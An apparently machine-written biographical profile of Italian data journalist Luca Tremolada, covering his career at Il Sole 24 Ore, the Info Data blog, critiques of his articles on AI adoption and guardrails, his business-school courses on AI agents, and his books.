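# Luca Tremolada, data journalist at Il Sole 24 Ore and founder of Info Data

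## Training and career at Il Sole 24 Ore

Luca Tremolada is an Italian journalist who covers data, science and technology for Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's national business daily. He has spent most of his career at the newspaper and its sister outlets, and in 2011 he founded Info Data, the newspaper's data journalism blog. He now writes mostly about artificial intelligence.

Tremolada has worked in print, radio, television and online, all within the Il Sole 24 Ore Group. The group publishes the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore in Milan. It also runs a radio station, Radio 24, and a news agency, Radiocor, and Fabio Tamburini is editor-in-chief of all three, according to the group's *The 2025 Ambrogino d'Oro Award goes to Fabio Tamburini*. The group recently rebranded itself for the newspaper's 160th anniversary, according to its *Federico Silvestri Named Media Person of the Year*.

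Much of his work has appeared in Nòva24, the newspaper's section for science, technology and innovation. The journalist Luca De Biase founded Nòva24 in 2005, according to *Luca De Biase*, a short biography on re-imagine.eu.

Data journalism is reporting in which the story or its main evidence comes from collecting, analysing and charting data. Business reporters have always quoted figures, often ones that a company or ministry chose for them. A data journalist obtains the whole dataset, cleans it, looks for a pattern that nobody has announced and draws the chart. If the pattern holds up when checked, it becomes the article. Info Data's motto, which appears above posts such as Tremolada's *Torna AI Agent Survival Kit. Tutto quello che c'è da sapere* (2026), is "Le notizie raccontate con i numeri" ("the news told with numbers").

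### The CV and its limits

Nearly every date for Tremolada's early career comes from his *Curriculum vitae* (2017), which he completed on Europass, the European Union's standard form, and which is dated 4 May 2017. The Italian National Olympic Committee (CONI) has a copy on its website. Readers could easily mistake it for a current CV, but "present" in it means the spring of 2017.

The dates are also imprecise. Most entries start and end on 1 January, presumably because the form fills in that date when given only a year, so a job listed as running "from 1999 to 2011" could have been almost a year longer or shorter than it appears. Tremolada chose the English job titles himself, and at least one is misleading.

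Tremolada's own CV is the only source for his studies, but his posts at Il Sole can also be checked against the newspaper's staff page, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Luca Tremolada, le ultime notizie*. Two festivals where he has spoken have published short biographies as well: International Journalism Festival's *Luca Tremolada*, from the annual gathering of journalists in Perugia, and Festival dell'Economia di Trento's *Luca Tremolada*, from a 2026 economics festival in which Il Sole is involved. All three texts broadly agree with the CV, but this is weak support because they share one sentence almost word for word, on the media he has worked in and his focus on economics, science and technology. They probably go back to a single original, most likely written by Tremolada himself. The staff page is still the best of the three because his employer stands behind it.

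### Milan, Bologna and the first newsrooms

Tremolada began studying political, economic and social sciences at university in Milan in 1989. His entry lists no degree or end date (the form shows "present"), so it doesn't show when he left or whether he graduated.

Nine years later, from 1998 to 2000, Tremolada took a master's in journalism at the Istituto Formazione Giornalistica (IFG), a journalism school in Bologna. His CV also lists him as a news editor at Pmf Milano Finanza, a financial news agency, from 1998 to 1999, so the job overlapped with the first year of the course. Italian journalism schools commonly send students on newsroom placements, but Tremolada does not explain how he combined the two. An agency sells short, fast items to other newsrooms and to financial firms, and someone who starts there learns early to read company results and market figures quickly.

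Tremolada's International Journalism Festival biography names three employers besides Il Sole: Repubblica.it, the website of the national daily La Repubblica; Radio Popolare, a Milan radio station; and Class Editori, a publisher. Class Editori is probably the agency job under another name, because Milano Finanza belongs to the Class group, according to Young Factor's *Fabio Tamburini bio*. Repubblica.it and Radio Popolare are missing from the CV, and the festival biography gives no dates or job titles for them. The work could have been freelance in the 1990s, during the long gap between university and Bologna, or on short contracts somewhat later.

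### Television, newspaper, radio

Tremolada joined the Il Sole group in 1999 at 24 Ore.tv, a financial news channel that Il Sole had founded. He says he was a news editor there from 1999 to 2011. His colleague Andrea Biondi, who specialises in media and telecommunications at the newspaper, also spent a year on the channel's all-news team before joining the daily in 2003, according to Festival dell'Economia di Trento's *Andrea Biondi*.

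The CV then lists Tremolada as "Science and Tech Editor" at "Il Sole24 Ore - Nòva24" from 2001, but the Nòva24 section did not exist until 2005. He probably started on the newspaper's science and technology coverage in 2001, moved to the new section when it opened, and later used its name for the whole period. This fits his account in *Intelligenza* (2026), his book with Zanella on AI and work. He looks back to the end of 2022 and mentions twenty years of science journalism, which would mean he started in about 2002.

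The "editor" in Tremolada's title is probably a translation of *redattore*, which in an Italian newsroom means a staff journalist who both writes and edits copy. The English word is misleading because it suggests that he ran the science and technology section, but De Biase ran it from 2005, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Luca De Biase, le ultime notizie* confirms. The staff page also supports this reading, since it describes Tremolada only as a member of Nòva24's science desk who writes about science, innovation, technology and creativity, in print and online.

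In 2009 and 2010 he also wrote and presented Novalab24, a daily science programme on Radio 24. The staff page also lists him in both roles. If the CV's dates are right, he spent about a year hosting the show while working as a television news editor and a newspaper science journalist, though rounded dates may exaggerate the overlap. The overlap is plausible because the three outlets had the same owner, which had good reason to use one specialist in all of them.

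The television job ended in 2011, the year he launched Info Data.

### The technology desk

In 2016 Tremolada became desk editor of Tecnologia, the technology channel of the newspaper's website. Desk editors mostly work on other people's articles, choosing and ordering stories, writing headlines and making corrections before publication. He kept reporting as well, and at the top of his CV he describes himself as "Data and Desk Tech editor". According to the staff page, he coordinates the channel, writes for both the newspaper and the site, and is keen on video games and numbers. He also kept a blog at Il Sole, Goozo, on pop and digital culture.

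The same staff page lists three awards. In 2016 Tremolada won the Gabriele Lanfredini prize in the information category. According to Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, which has also received the prize, the union of artisans of the province of Milan set it up with the city's Chamber of Commerce in memory of the union's long-serving secretary general. It rewards excellence in the crafts and people who help promote them. The staff page does not include the jury's reasons for choosing Tremolada. The other two awards are an undated State Street journalism prize in the "Innovation" category and the journalism award at DStars 2019.

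Il Sole last updated this biography on 9 February 2022. It is good evidence that he was running the technology channel then, some six years after he took over the desk, but not that he still does. He still writes for the newspaper. In November 2025 Il Sole 24 Ore (2025) published his report on ChatGPT 5.1, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that let users pick its tone and personality. On 25 June 2026 the newspaper published his article on Jalapeño, a chip from OpenAI, and at the end of October he was still signing posts on Info Data.

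### Artificial intelligence

His articles from about ten days around the start of June 2026 show roughly what he covers. He wrote about the American AI company Anthropic opening an office in Milan, then reported from Taipei during the Computex trade fair on Nvidia's new chips for data centres and personal computers and on the plans of Asus, the Taiwanese computer maker. In between, he wrote about why AI is so strong at mathematics. He also covered a folding phone from Motorola.

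Most of this is industry reporting. Tremolada introduced an interview with an Asus executive by comparing AI to the alchemists' Holy Grail. He wrote that device makers have searched for years for something that would persuade people to replace their phones, computers and televisions, and hope they have found it in AI. In another report, he contrasted the Californian race to build the most powerful model with the task facing Asian electronics manufacturers, who have to find products to put the technology in. These pieces cover the companies' commercial prospects more than how the software works.

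Behind ChatGPT and its rivals is the large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces language in reply to a request. In the introduction to *Intelligenza*, Tremolada explains what was new about it by way of the older language software he had tried before. Programmers gave those systems handwritten rules, dictionaries and diagrams of sentence structure. Such a program could cope with "the cat eats the mouse", but it lost its way as soon as someone changed the word order or used a synonym. ChatGPT took the question and its context in stride. (Tremolada calls the older systems "natural language processing". Specialists normally use that name for the whole field, language models included.)

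Tremolada first used ChatGPT in November 2022, the month it came out, and asked it to write a science and technology article in his own style. It did so immediately, but he decided his job was safe because it made up facts, lacked precision and was very boring. Three years later he was less sure. "I no longer have that much confidence, but I remain optimistic", he writes in *What skills are needed to work with artificial intelligence*, an English extract published by Il Sole 24 Ore. He is optimistic partly because he has learned to use the tools well enough that they no longer seem like magic.

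By the autumn of 2026 he was writing mainly about AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as opening files or sending mail, instead of only answering. In *Dalla chat all'agente*, Tremolada (2026) compared chat to a video game's tutorial and agents to the real game. He wrote the post to promote a course he coordinates at the newspaper's business school, which explains some of its enthusiasm. In a more sober passage of a second course announcement, two weeks later, he argued that once a model writes code, queries a database or closes a support ticket by itself, a company has an organisational problem, and the wording of the prompt matters less than the more awkward question of who is responsible for the result.

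## Info Data, the blog he founded

Tremolada's CV dates the start of Info Data to 13 March 2011. This is one of the few exact dates in the CV, so he may have taken it from the blog's first post. He calls himself "founder and producer", which suggests that he commissions and publishes other people's work as well as writing his own. His International Journalism Festival biography confirms that he writes about data journalism on the blog, but the date and job title come from him.

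Info Data started in Italy, where the media system seems reluctant to innovate, according to Porlezza and Splendore's *From Open Journalism to Closed Data* (2019). The paper also notes that Italian data journalists are generally freelancers. Info Data probably relied on freelancers too, since by Tremolada's count it had more than 20 contributors by 2017, a lot for a newspaper to employ on one blog.

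One contributor was Filippo Mastroianni, who lists both Il Sole 24 Ore and The Information Lab on his profile on the chart-sharing site Tableau Public, *Filippo Mastroianni*. In *GDP* (2017), a February post on his own blog, he wrote that working for the newspaper meant analysing things he had never analysed before. He had just written an Info Data article on the latest growth figures, in which Italy's economy had grown by 0.2% in a quarter, half the euro area's rate. That July he charted Wimbledon's past champions in time for the final, as he recalls in *TALKIN' ABOUT DATA* (2017). Both times he wrote the text and drew the charts himself.

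Some posts are signed only "Infodata", which doesn't reliably show who wrote them. On 20 July 2026 the blog published *I guardrails sono i sistemi che impediscono a un modello di generare* (2026), an explanation of AI guardrails, under that name. Two days later the same text reappeared with a new headline and Tremolada's byline.

The blog's menu covers general news, the economy, finance, regulation, politics, science, sport and technology. A row below these subjects lists eight recurring topics. Six are about data itself, including "Statistica spiegata" ("statistics explained"), "Cronaca critica dei dati" ("critical reporting on data"), "Pensiero critico dei dati" ("critical thinking about data") and "Dataviz and tools". The other two are "Coronavirus" and "Number of the Day". Info Data also has a section on 24+, the newspaper's subscription site, whose menu appears above articles such as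 Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI e regole, con l'algoritmo al volante* (2026).

### How many people use AI

On 4 August 2026, Info Data reran *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026), an article on AI use around the world, in its summer series "Il meglio di Info Data '26" ("the best of Info Data '26"). The original probably dates from May, because Microsoft published the underlying report that month and the blog stored one of the article's images in a folder for May. The article is signed "Infodata", so there is no basis for crediting it to Tremolada.

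According to the headline, 17.8% of working-age adults worldwide use AI regularly. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. Both numbers come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which the writers cite and link to. They say they analysed its results, and they added three charts made with Tableau, a data visualisation program.

Microsoft did not survey anyone to get the figure. Five of its researchers explain the method in a paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They start from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers and tablets send to the company unless the user opts out. It reveals which users visited any of 19 AI tools, among them ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The basic formula for each country is:

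AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

Only the share of Microsoft users is observed almost directly. To estimate how many people have a computer or tablet, Misra and colleagues divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows's market share, compare the result with the working-age population and rescale it. For phones, they take the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic and assume that AI use splits the same way. They admit this is difficult to validate.

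They also subtract an estimate of how many people use AI on both kinds of device. If 20% of a country's adults used it on a computer and 10% on a phone, they would estimate the overlap at 2% (a fifth of the 10%) and the total at 28%. This treats the two habits as independent, but someone who uses ChatGPT on a computer is more likely than average to use it on a phone, so the true overlap is probably larger and the published total slightly too high.

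If a country's opt-in rate for data sharing is below average, Microsoft also blends the country's AI-use figure with the global one. At half the average rate, the two figures count equally. This correction matters in parts of Europe, where most users refuse to share their data.

Info Data uses the word "regularly", which the data do not support. Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at all during the period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's earlier figures with notes on the method, states that one visit is enough, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

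Microsoft's figures cover people with at least 90 minutes a month of any activity that Microsoft tracks, as Our World in Data explains. The writers describe this as at least 90 minutes of interacting with AI, which is probably where they got "regularly". Microsoft uses the threshold to exclude people who, for example, switch on a Windows laptop for ten minutes a month and do everything else on a phone. They would look like people who never use AI, which would lower the estimate. If the threshold applied to time spent on AI, everyone left in the sample would be an AI user and there would be no share to calculate.

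The mistake is understandable, because in April 2026 Our World in Data still described the threshold as unclear in an earlier version of the page *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

The figure also leaves out a good deal of AI use because it does not cover AI features inside other software, such as office programs and company systems, and has little data from Russia, Iran and parts of China. Someone who uses AI only to rewrite paragraphs in a word processor, for example, is not counted as a user. Many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa get a regional average instead of their own estimate, according to a later version of the Our World in Data page (2026). In the 2025 paper, Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all have the same figure, 6.37%.

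Those gaps matter for the article's main conclusion, that the world is moving at two speeds. Usage was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the writers warn that this difference of about twelve points could grow. It has already grown from 10.6 points in the second half of 2025. But the North started from a higher level, so the relative growth rates were closer, at about 11% in the North and 9% in the South. Microsoft's statement that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North suggests a much larger difference.

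The explanation for the gap is better supported. Microsoft attributes it to electricity, internet access and digital skills, and Misra and colleagues have some evidence for the role of internet access. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates, about 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. People there seem to want AI about as much as anyone else once they can get online.

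Elsewhere the article follows its source less closely. The writers say "the study" attributes the United States' ranking of only 21st, at 31.3%, partly to the size of its workforce, and Europe's good results to digitised companies and fast broadband. Neither explanation is in Microsoft's report, which gives no reason for the American ranking and does not discuss Europe as a region. The writers may have taken them from other coverage.

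They then show how uneven adoption is within the country by citing a separate study, in which 22.4% of workers in Washington State use AI, compared with 13.1% in South Dakota. But even the higher figure is well below the 31.3% they just gave for the whole United States. The two studies clearly measure different things, and it would have helped to say so.

For an Italian business newspaper, the most useful comparison is between figures for Italy. Microsoft ranks the country 25th in the world for AI use, at 30.2%. In April 2026 Italy's statistics agency, ISTAT, reported that only 19.9% of Italians aged 16 to 74 had used AI tools in 2025, against a European average of 32.7%, according to Reuters' *Italy is euro zone laggard on AI usage, official data shows* (2026). ISTAT's survey covers an earlier period and includes people in their late sixties and early seventies, which lowers its figure.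 But Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was already 27.8%, and age probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The rankings also differ. In ISTAT's comparison only Romania did worse than Italy, while the table in the 2025 paper puts Italy ahead of Portugal, Greece and, narrowly, Finland. ISTAT asked people directly and Microsoft inferred their behaviour from Windows computers, so the survey is the better measure for Italy. Microsoft's estimate is more useful for tracking quarterly changes across many countries.

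### Tremolada on guardrails

Tremolada's article of 22 July 2026, *Perché i modelli di Ai hanno bisogno di "guardrails" e di "regole"*, explains a technology and does not use a dataset. It also ran in the summer series. The first version probably appeared in early March, since the blog stored the images in a March folder and one of them, a screenshot of OpenAI's website, has 4 March 2026 in its file name.

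He wrote it because of a dispute between Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contracts with the department prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove those prohibitions by 27 February, and it refused, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

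The administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label it had never given to an American company. This stopped government contractors and suppliers from doing business with the company, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI meanwhile reached its own deal with the department. On 2 March it announced extra wording to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). A week later Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government, according to the Italian newsletter LeggeZero's *Anthropic Vs. Department of War (Episodio 1)* (2026).

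Tremolada links to a 24+ article for the news and focuses on how the technology works. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI model from producing dangerous, illegal or unethical content. He begins with the word's literal meaning, the metal barriers that keep cars on the road, and describes language models as extremely powerful engines that would become unpredictable without limits.

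In Tremolada's account, protection begins before anyone uses the model. Developers filter the training data to remove material such as weapons manuals. They then train the model to refuse problematic requests, so that someone who asks how to build a bomb gets a refusal and an explanation. He also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training process rewards the useful and safe ones. He compares this to teaching good manners to an incredibly intelligent parrot. He presents it as separate from training a model to refuse, but the two overlap a lot in practice because human ratings are one of the main ways to teach refusals.

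More protection operates while people use the model. A second AI model can check questions and answers, and block or change anything that looks risky. The company also writes rules into the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. With several layers, a request that gets past one may still be stopped by another. Tremolada adds that every security system also leads to attempts to get around it.

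He then turns to a larger problem, alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values. "Superalignment", a term he traces to OpenAI, is the same problem for systems more intelligent than people. He writes that if such a system designed drugs or simulated political strategies with goals slightly different from ours, the impact could be enormous. He finds it paradoxical that companies often use other AI systems to keep AI under control.

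His comparison of the leading models is the weakest part. He presents Claude as the cautious one, because Anthropic trains it to judge and correct its own answers against a written list of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. He presents ChatGPT as the compromise between safety and usefulness, and with Gemini he emphasises the controls built into Google's wider services, such as email and documents. These are recognisable differences of emphasis, but he gives no test results for any of them, and his evidence that Claude is among the safest is that many developers think so. Refusal rates or results from attempts to break each model would have been natural to include on a blog about data.

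Tremolada plainly thinks that models need limits, and he takes this for granted in his headline. His explanation helps less with the question of who should set them, which Anthropic and the department were fighting about. Hegseth's demand concerned contract terms, which govern what a customer may do with a model, while most of the guardrails in the article govern what the model will write. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions could easily let through a request to sort a million location records, because nothing in the text looks dangerous, even if the purpose is mass surveillance. One of the government's threats, that it might invoke the Defense Production Act, involved both kinds of limit. Schneier on Security notes that this could have forced Anthropic to drop the contract terms or perhaps even to alter the model itself.

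## Teaching and public talks

Tremolada taught data journalism before he founded Info Data. His CV lists a course on it from February to December 2010, in a journalism master's that the University of Milan ran with a training institute, IFG. This was probably Milan's own IFG, not the Bologna school with the same initials where he had trained. The subject was still new, as the Guardian had started its Datablog, one of the first at a large newspaper, only the year before.

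In February 2011, a month before the blog began, he started teaching at 24 Ore Business School in Milan. He taught data journalism in its master's in political and economic journalism, and taught on a digital marketing and communication course. That month he also took up an "honorary fellowship" at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan, in a course on information and communication law for companies and the media. He still held all three roles in spring 2017.

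Tremolada's "honorary fellowship" was probably a more modest role than the title suggests. The longer biography in Festival dell'Economia di Trento's *La lezione è finita* (2025) calls him a *cultore della materia* at the Cattolica. Italian universities give this title, normally unpaid, to outside experts who help a professor, usually by sitting on exam boards or leading an occasional seminar. The biography also calls him a researcher at the Cattolica, but the CV lists no research job there.

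From February to December 2016 he taught in the business school's master's in big data and business analytics. According to the Trento biography, he has also taught an elective course on big data for business economics students at the Università del Piemonte Orientale, a public university in north-west Italy. The biography gives no date for the course, but he probably taught it after May 2017, because he had little reason to leave a university course out of his CV.

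### The business school and the newspaper

The school that runs both of his 2026 courses has close commercial ties to his employer, Il Sole 24 Ore, which founded it in 1994 and still owned it when Tremolada began teaching there. The newspaper sold the school in 2017 to Palamon Capital Partners, a British investment fund, according to the Italian training company Digit’Ed (2023). The school joined Digit’Ed's group in 2023.

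The newspaper's publisher returned to the training business in December 2025. It sold its 15% share of a separate training company, Sole 24 ORE Formazione, to Digit'Ed and put part of the money into a minority stake in Digit'Ed's parent company, according to Gruppo 24 ORE's *Il Sole 24 Ore e Digit'Ed insieme per la formazione* (2025). The deal also gave Digit'Ed an exclusive licence to use the name Sole 24 Ore Business School, for which the publisher receives revenue. The school adopted the name in July 2026. Journalists from the newspaper's group were joining its teaching staff, according to Gruppo Il Sole 24 ORE's *Formazione, nasce Sole 24 Ore Business School* (2026).

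Il Sole has a financial interest in the school through a stake and a licence. The publisher did not announce the size of the stake or the terms of the licence, so it is unclear whether it earns more from the licence when more students enrol.

In his announcements on Info Data, Tremolada names the school but mentions neither the stake nor the licence. The blog files them under its ordinary subject headings, such as technology and science, where readers could mistake them for articles. Links at the foot of two of the 2026 announcements suggest that Info Data published at least eleven posts about AI courses in 2025. These posts advertised an introductory course called AI Survival Kit, a new course in AI journalism, and a course on AI, management and communication in its eleventh edition. The titles don't show which of these courses Tremolada directed.

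### AI Agent Survival Kit

AI Agent Survival Kit is a 24-hour online course for managers, professionals and department heads who have to decide which work to hand to AI agents. It started in February 2026. Info Data's August announcement of the third edition, *Terza edizione di Ai Agent Survival Kit* (2026), still links to the second edition's page on the Sole 24 ORE Formazione website, so the course probably began there and later moved to the business school. The third edition was due to start on 25 September, with others to follow in November 2026 and February and April 2027.

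Tremolada directs the course. The August post names him as its coordinator, and in *Dal prompt alla delega*, Tremolada (2026) describes himself, in the third person, as its scientific coordinator. In Italian professional courses, that title usually means the person who shapes the syllabus and chooses the teachers. He probably does some of the teaching too. The August post includes him in a team of five, and although he doesn't name himself among the teachers in September, that list is only partial.

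On 31 October the Info Data blog republished his September text almost unchanged, under the title *Cosa c'è oltre il chatbot e l'intelligenza artificiale generativa?* (2026) and signed "Infodata". The opening lines now advertise three editions, starting in November, but the practical details at the end still list four, including the September one.

The course costs €2,200 plus a €150 enrolment fee, both before VAT, or just under €100 an hour. Students who attend at least 80% of the live lessons receive a certificate. The announcements mention no exam, so the certificate is weak evidence that someone can use an agent well.

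The first of the four modules covers what an agent is and which company tasks are worth delegating to one. Students draw a map of the agents that could work in their own jobs. Tremolada writes that this is when people discover how little they know about their own processes. That is plausible, since someone who has approved invoices for years may never have had to write down what makes one suspicious.

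In the second module, the teacher demonstrates five tools live, using automations he runs himself. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity are coding agents. Lovable builds applications from a plain-language description, and Hermes is open-source software that runs agents on models stored on the user's own computers. The August announcement for the same edition listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot instead, so either the syllabus changed within a month or the first version was imprecise.

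The third module moves from prompts to code. Students take a small application from a technical specification to a working program. They also learn to connect agents to a company's documents and existing software.

The fourth is about the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data, tools and services. Without a common standard, a company has to build a separate connection for each combination of model and program. With one, it can make its customer database available once to any agent that supports the protocol. The protocol standardises how an agent asks for data, but the company still has to decide what the agent may read or change, and an agent with too much access can do damage. Tremolada therefore overstates the protocol's benefits when he says it makes these connections secure.

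### Delegating work and checking the result

Tremolada treats delegation as a management skill. The main exercise is in the second module, where each student chooses a task from their own company and uses a worksheet to write a "delegation brief" for an agent. The class then watches an agent carry out some of the briefs and discusses the results.

The announcement doesn't list the worksheet's headings, but the exercise is clearly useful. A manager can ask an experienced colleague to "deal with the complaints" without explaining much, because the colleague knows which customers matter and when to ask for help. An agent may know none of this, so the brief has to specify which messages to read, what counts as urgent, what the agent may promise and when it must stop and ask a person. Running the brief in front of the class quickly shows what the student forgot.

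Tremolada claims that when an AI agent fails, the cause is almost always a bad request, not the agent's stupidity. This is a useful rule for students, who can improve their instructions but not the model, but it overstates how often the request is to blame. If a manager asks for last year's sales by region and specifies the file, dates and format, the agent may still count duplicate rows twice or drop every sale with no region attached, and produce a tidy report with the wrong total. A clearer brief might prevent some of these mistakes, but the manager has to check the figures to find the rest.

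The course teaches checking in its last exercise. Students give an agent a company dataset, have it analyse the data and build an automatic report, and then evaluate its errors. Tremolada writes that agents make mistakes and that knowing how they make them is half the job. This is more convincing than his remark about bad requests, and it fits his background, since a data journalist has to recalculate a suspicious total before publishing it. But he doesn't say how students find the errors. Recalculating a sample of the figures from the original data takes longer but works better than reading the report for plausibility, which will catch absurd numbers but miss believable errors.

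Tremolada opens the announcement by asking who is responsible for an agent's work. He comes closest to an answer in a subheading, "da utenti a committenti" ("from users to clients"). A *committente* is someone who commissions work from another person, such as a homeowner who hires a builder. The word suggests that the manager who writes the brief also answers for the result, but Tremolada doesn't say so explicitly, and none of the four modules is about law.

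### AI Strategy & Intelligent Agent Economy

The master's includes a module on ethics, regulation and public administration that covers the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The course was due to start on 23 October 2026 and consists of 40 hours of live online lessons over five weekends. It is much smaller than an Italian university master's, which requires at least 60 credits, or about 1,500 hours of work. "Master" is also a common name in Italy for shorter professional courses.

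Tremolada is the scientific coordinator of this course too. *Nuova edizione del Master AI Strategy & Intelligent Agent Economy* (Tremolada, 2026) identifies the coordinator as the post's author, and the byline is his. He doesn't list himself among the teachers, but this list is also partial.

The master's is for much the same students as the shorter course, AI Agent Survival Kit: managers, professionals and heads of department who must decide how to bring agents into a company, or explain it to the people who decide. They don't need to know how to program. One module of the master's has the same title as the first module of AI Agent Survival Kit, and another uses the same five tools.

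The extra hours are mostly about business. Some of the nine modules cover the history of AI, start-ups that build agents, and how to turn an impressive demonstration into a lasting project. Two modules are about data, including one on generating code and analysing data. In it, Tremolada argues that once AI writes the code, the valuable people are those who can ask the right questions about the data. This argument is the closest link between these courses and the ones he taught in 2010 and 2011.

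The ninth and last module teaches students to map a company's processes before deciding where an agent belongs. Tremolada calls this mapping the starting point of every serious project, so its place at the end of the list is odd. A company that begins with the tool tends to automate whatever the tool does well, including steps it could have dropped.

Most of the teachers he names are entrepreneurs, managers or consultants. They include Andrea Cinelli, who founded the company Foolfarm, and Luciano Ballerano, a consultant who also teaches on the shorter course. Saporiti and Mastroianni, the Info Data contributor, have experience with data. The two guest speakers come from Microsoft and Salesforce, which both sell AI agents to companies. The speakers know the products well, but students deciding whether to buy an agent would also benefit from hearing from a customer for whom one didn't work.

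Tremolada ends with a sales argument, writing that agents are still a competitive advantage and not yet a minimum requirement, but that this will soon change. He gives no figures to support this. The business school's headline figure, that 90% of students find or change jobs within four months, covers its postgraduate master's programmes, so managers can learn little from it about what they would gain from a 40-hour course.

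### Festivals in Perugia and Trento

Tremolada has appeared at festivals since at least 2009, when, according to his CV, he was a speaker and moderator at the International Journalism Festival in Perugia. The CV doesn't give the titles or subjects of his sessions. He probably returned, because the biography on his festival speaker page mentions Info Data, so the festival must have written or updated it after the blog started in 2011.

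On 24 May 2025 he took part in "La lezione è finita" ("The lesson is over"), a session at the Trento Festival of Economics on how AI, social media and virtual reality are changing the way people learn. The listing has no summary, and it's unclear whether he gave a talk or moderated, so the title can't be taken as his own view. His view of teaching seems more conventional, since both his courses consist of live lessons at fixed times with an attendance requirement.

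Festival dell'Economia di Trento also lists him as a speaker in 2026, when the programme had more than 300 events between 20 and 24 May. An invitation to Trento is weaker evidence of outside interest in his work than one to Perugia, because his employer helps to run the festival. Il Sole 24 ORE Group (2026), which publishes his newspaper, says it devised the festival's current format in 2022 with Trentino Marketing, on behalf of the Autonomous Province of Trento. Four of the festival's twelve media partners that year were the group's outlets.

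## Books on start-ups and on AI at work

Tremolada and Luca De Biase, the founder of Nòva24, wrote *Fondatori* ("Founders"), a book about start-ups published by Hoepli. Tremolada's CV dates the book to 2016, but *Startup*, a set of lecture slides based on it and stored on the University of Trieste's teaching site, gives 2014.

The earlier date is almost certainly right. According to the slides, Italy's register of innovative start-ups had 1,600 companies in February 2014. They also describe WhatsApp as a company with fewer than 50 employees and 430 million users, and don't mention Facebook, which announced that same month that it would buy WhatsApp. A book written for 2016 would have newer numbers. The CV may refer to a later edition, or Tremolada may have misremembered the date.

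A start-up's first money usually comes from its founders, their families and their friends. Venture capital funds come next. They study the market, the technology and the team before investing, and release the money in rounds as the company reaches agreed targets. Founders can also use crowdfunding to raise small sums from many people, who donate, lend, pay for a future reward or buy shares. Investors hope to profit from the "exit", when the owners list the company on the stock market or sell it to an industrial firm or another fund.

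Fewer than 10% of start-ups reach a successful exit. Not all the others fail, since a company can trade for years without a buyer. The slides describe the death rate as high but give no figure for closures. Investors put about €110 million into Italian start-ups in each of 2012 and 2013, far less than in the larger Western economies.

### Two authors, four parts

*Intelligenza* is the eleventh volume in "Voci del lavoro nuovo" ("Voices of new work"), a series from the Milan publisher FrancoAngeli. Silvia Zanella, who co-wrote the book, also edits the series. She writes about human resources and management, and in the preface she calls *Intelligenza* an "instant onesto", an honest attempt at a quick book on a current subject. The book is for managers, personnel staff, team leaders and other employees.

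According to a footnote to the preface, Tremolada wrote the main argument, in fifteen chapters, as well as the introduction and the conclusion. Zanella wrote the ten practical boxes between the chapters, which fill just under 40 of the roughly 170 pages in the four parts, and five short reflections at the end.

The first part covers history, from a brief account of human work to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and today's fear of being left behind by AI. The second explains the technology, including its "frontiera frastagliata" ("jagged frontier"), the uneven line between tasks AI does well and similar-looking ones where it fails. The third, on people and skills, is by far the longest and covers a mix of topics, including schools, the law, factory robots, medical advice from ChatGPT, shopping by AI agents, and "vibe coding", which means describing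 a program in plain language and letting an AI write it. The last part is about organisations, and covers managers, productivity, and agents that deal with other agents.

Each of Zanella's boxes is named after a kind of intelligence, such as critical, emotional or ethical, and contains questions or exercises for a team. The governance box deals with "shadow AI", the tools employees use without telling the company. She wants managers to set rules and train people instead of simply banning the tools, and tells the employee who uses them secretly "non sei 'il problema': sei un segnale" ("you are not 'the problem': you are a signal"). This is good advice. If the accounts department is secretly pasting invoices into a chatbot, the company has a data protection problem, but the manager has also learned which task people most want to get rid of.

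Zanella discloses in a postscript to the preface that both authors used AI tools while writing. She says they enjoyed taking apart the tools' suggestions, but she does not say which passages began as suggestions. The copyright page reserves the right to train AI on the book.

### Competing with the machine

Tremolada starts with his first test of ChatGPT in 2022, which convinced him that his job was safe. Three years later, his advice is to stop competing: "Non è una gara, smettiamo di correre la stessa corsa" ("It isn't a race, let's stop running the same one"). In his and Zanella's introduction, he writes that nobody challenges a cheetah to a sprint or a mole to a digging contest, because we accept that evolution gave different bodies different talents. Yet we keep competing with computers at chess, in video games and in intelligence tests.

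Tremolada thinks people find language models harder to accept than animals because the human brain is terrible at dealing with things that act intelligently without being alive, conscious or responsible. He argues that people don feel they have to beat a dog because they know it can't talk, write or make long-term plans, but a language model uses words, makes decisions and seems to understand. He prefers to compare AI to an external hard disk, extra capacity that people can connect to their own minds.

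This is sensible advice for someone learning to use the tools, but it is less helpful to someone worried about a salary, because workers don't decide whether they have to compete with AI. A cheetah can't replace an employee, but an employer can easily compare the price of an AI subscription with the cost of a junior employee. Tremolada's own story shows how hard his advice is to follow, since he was relieved in 2022 because the machine had lost.

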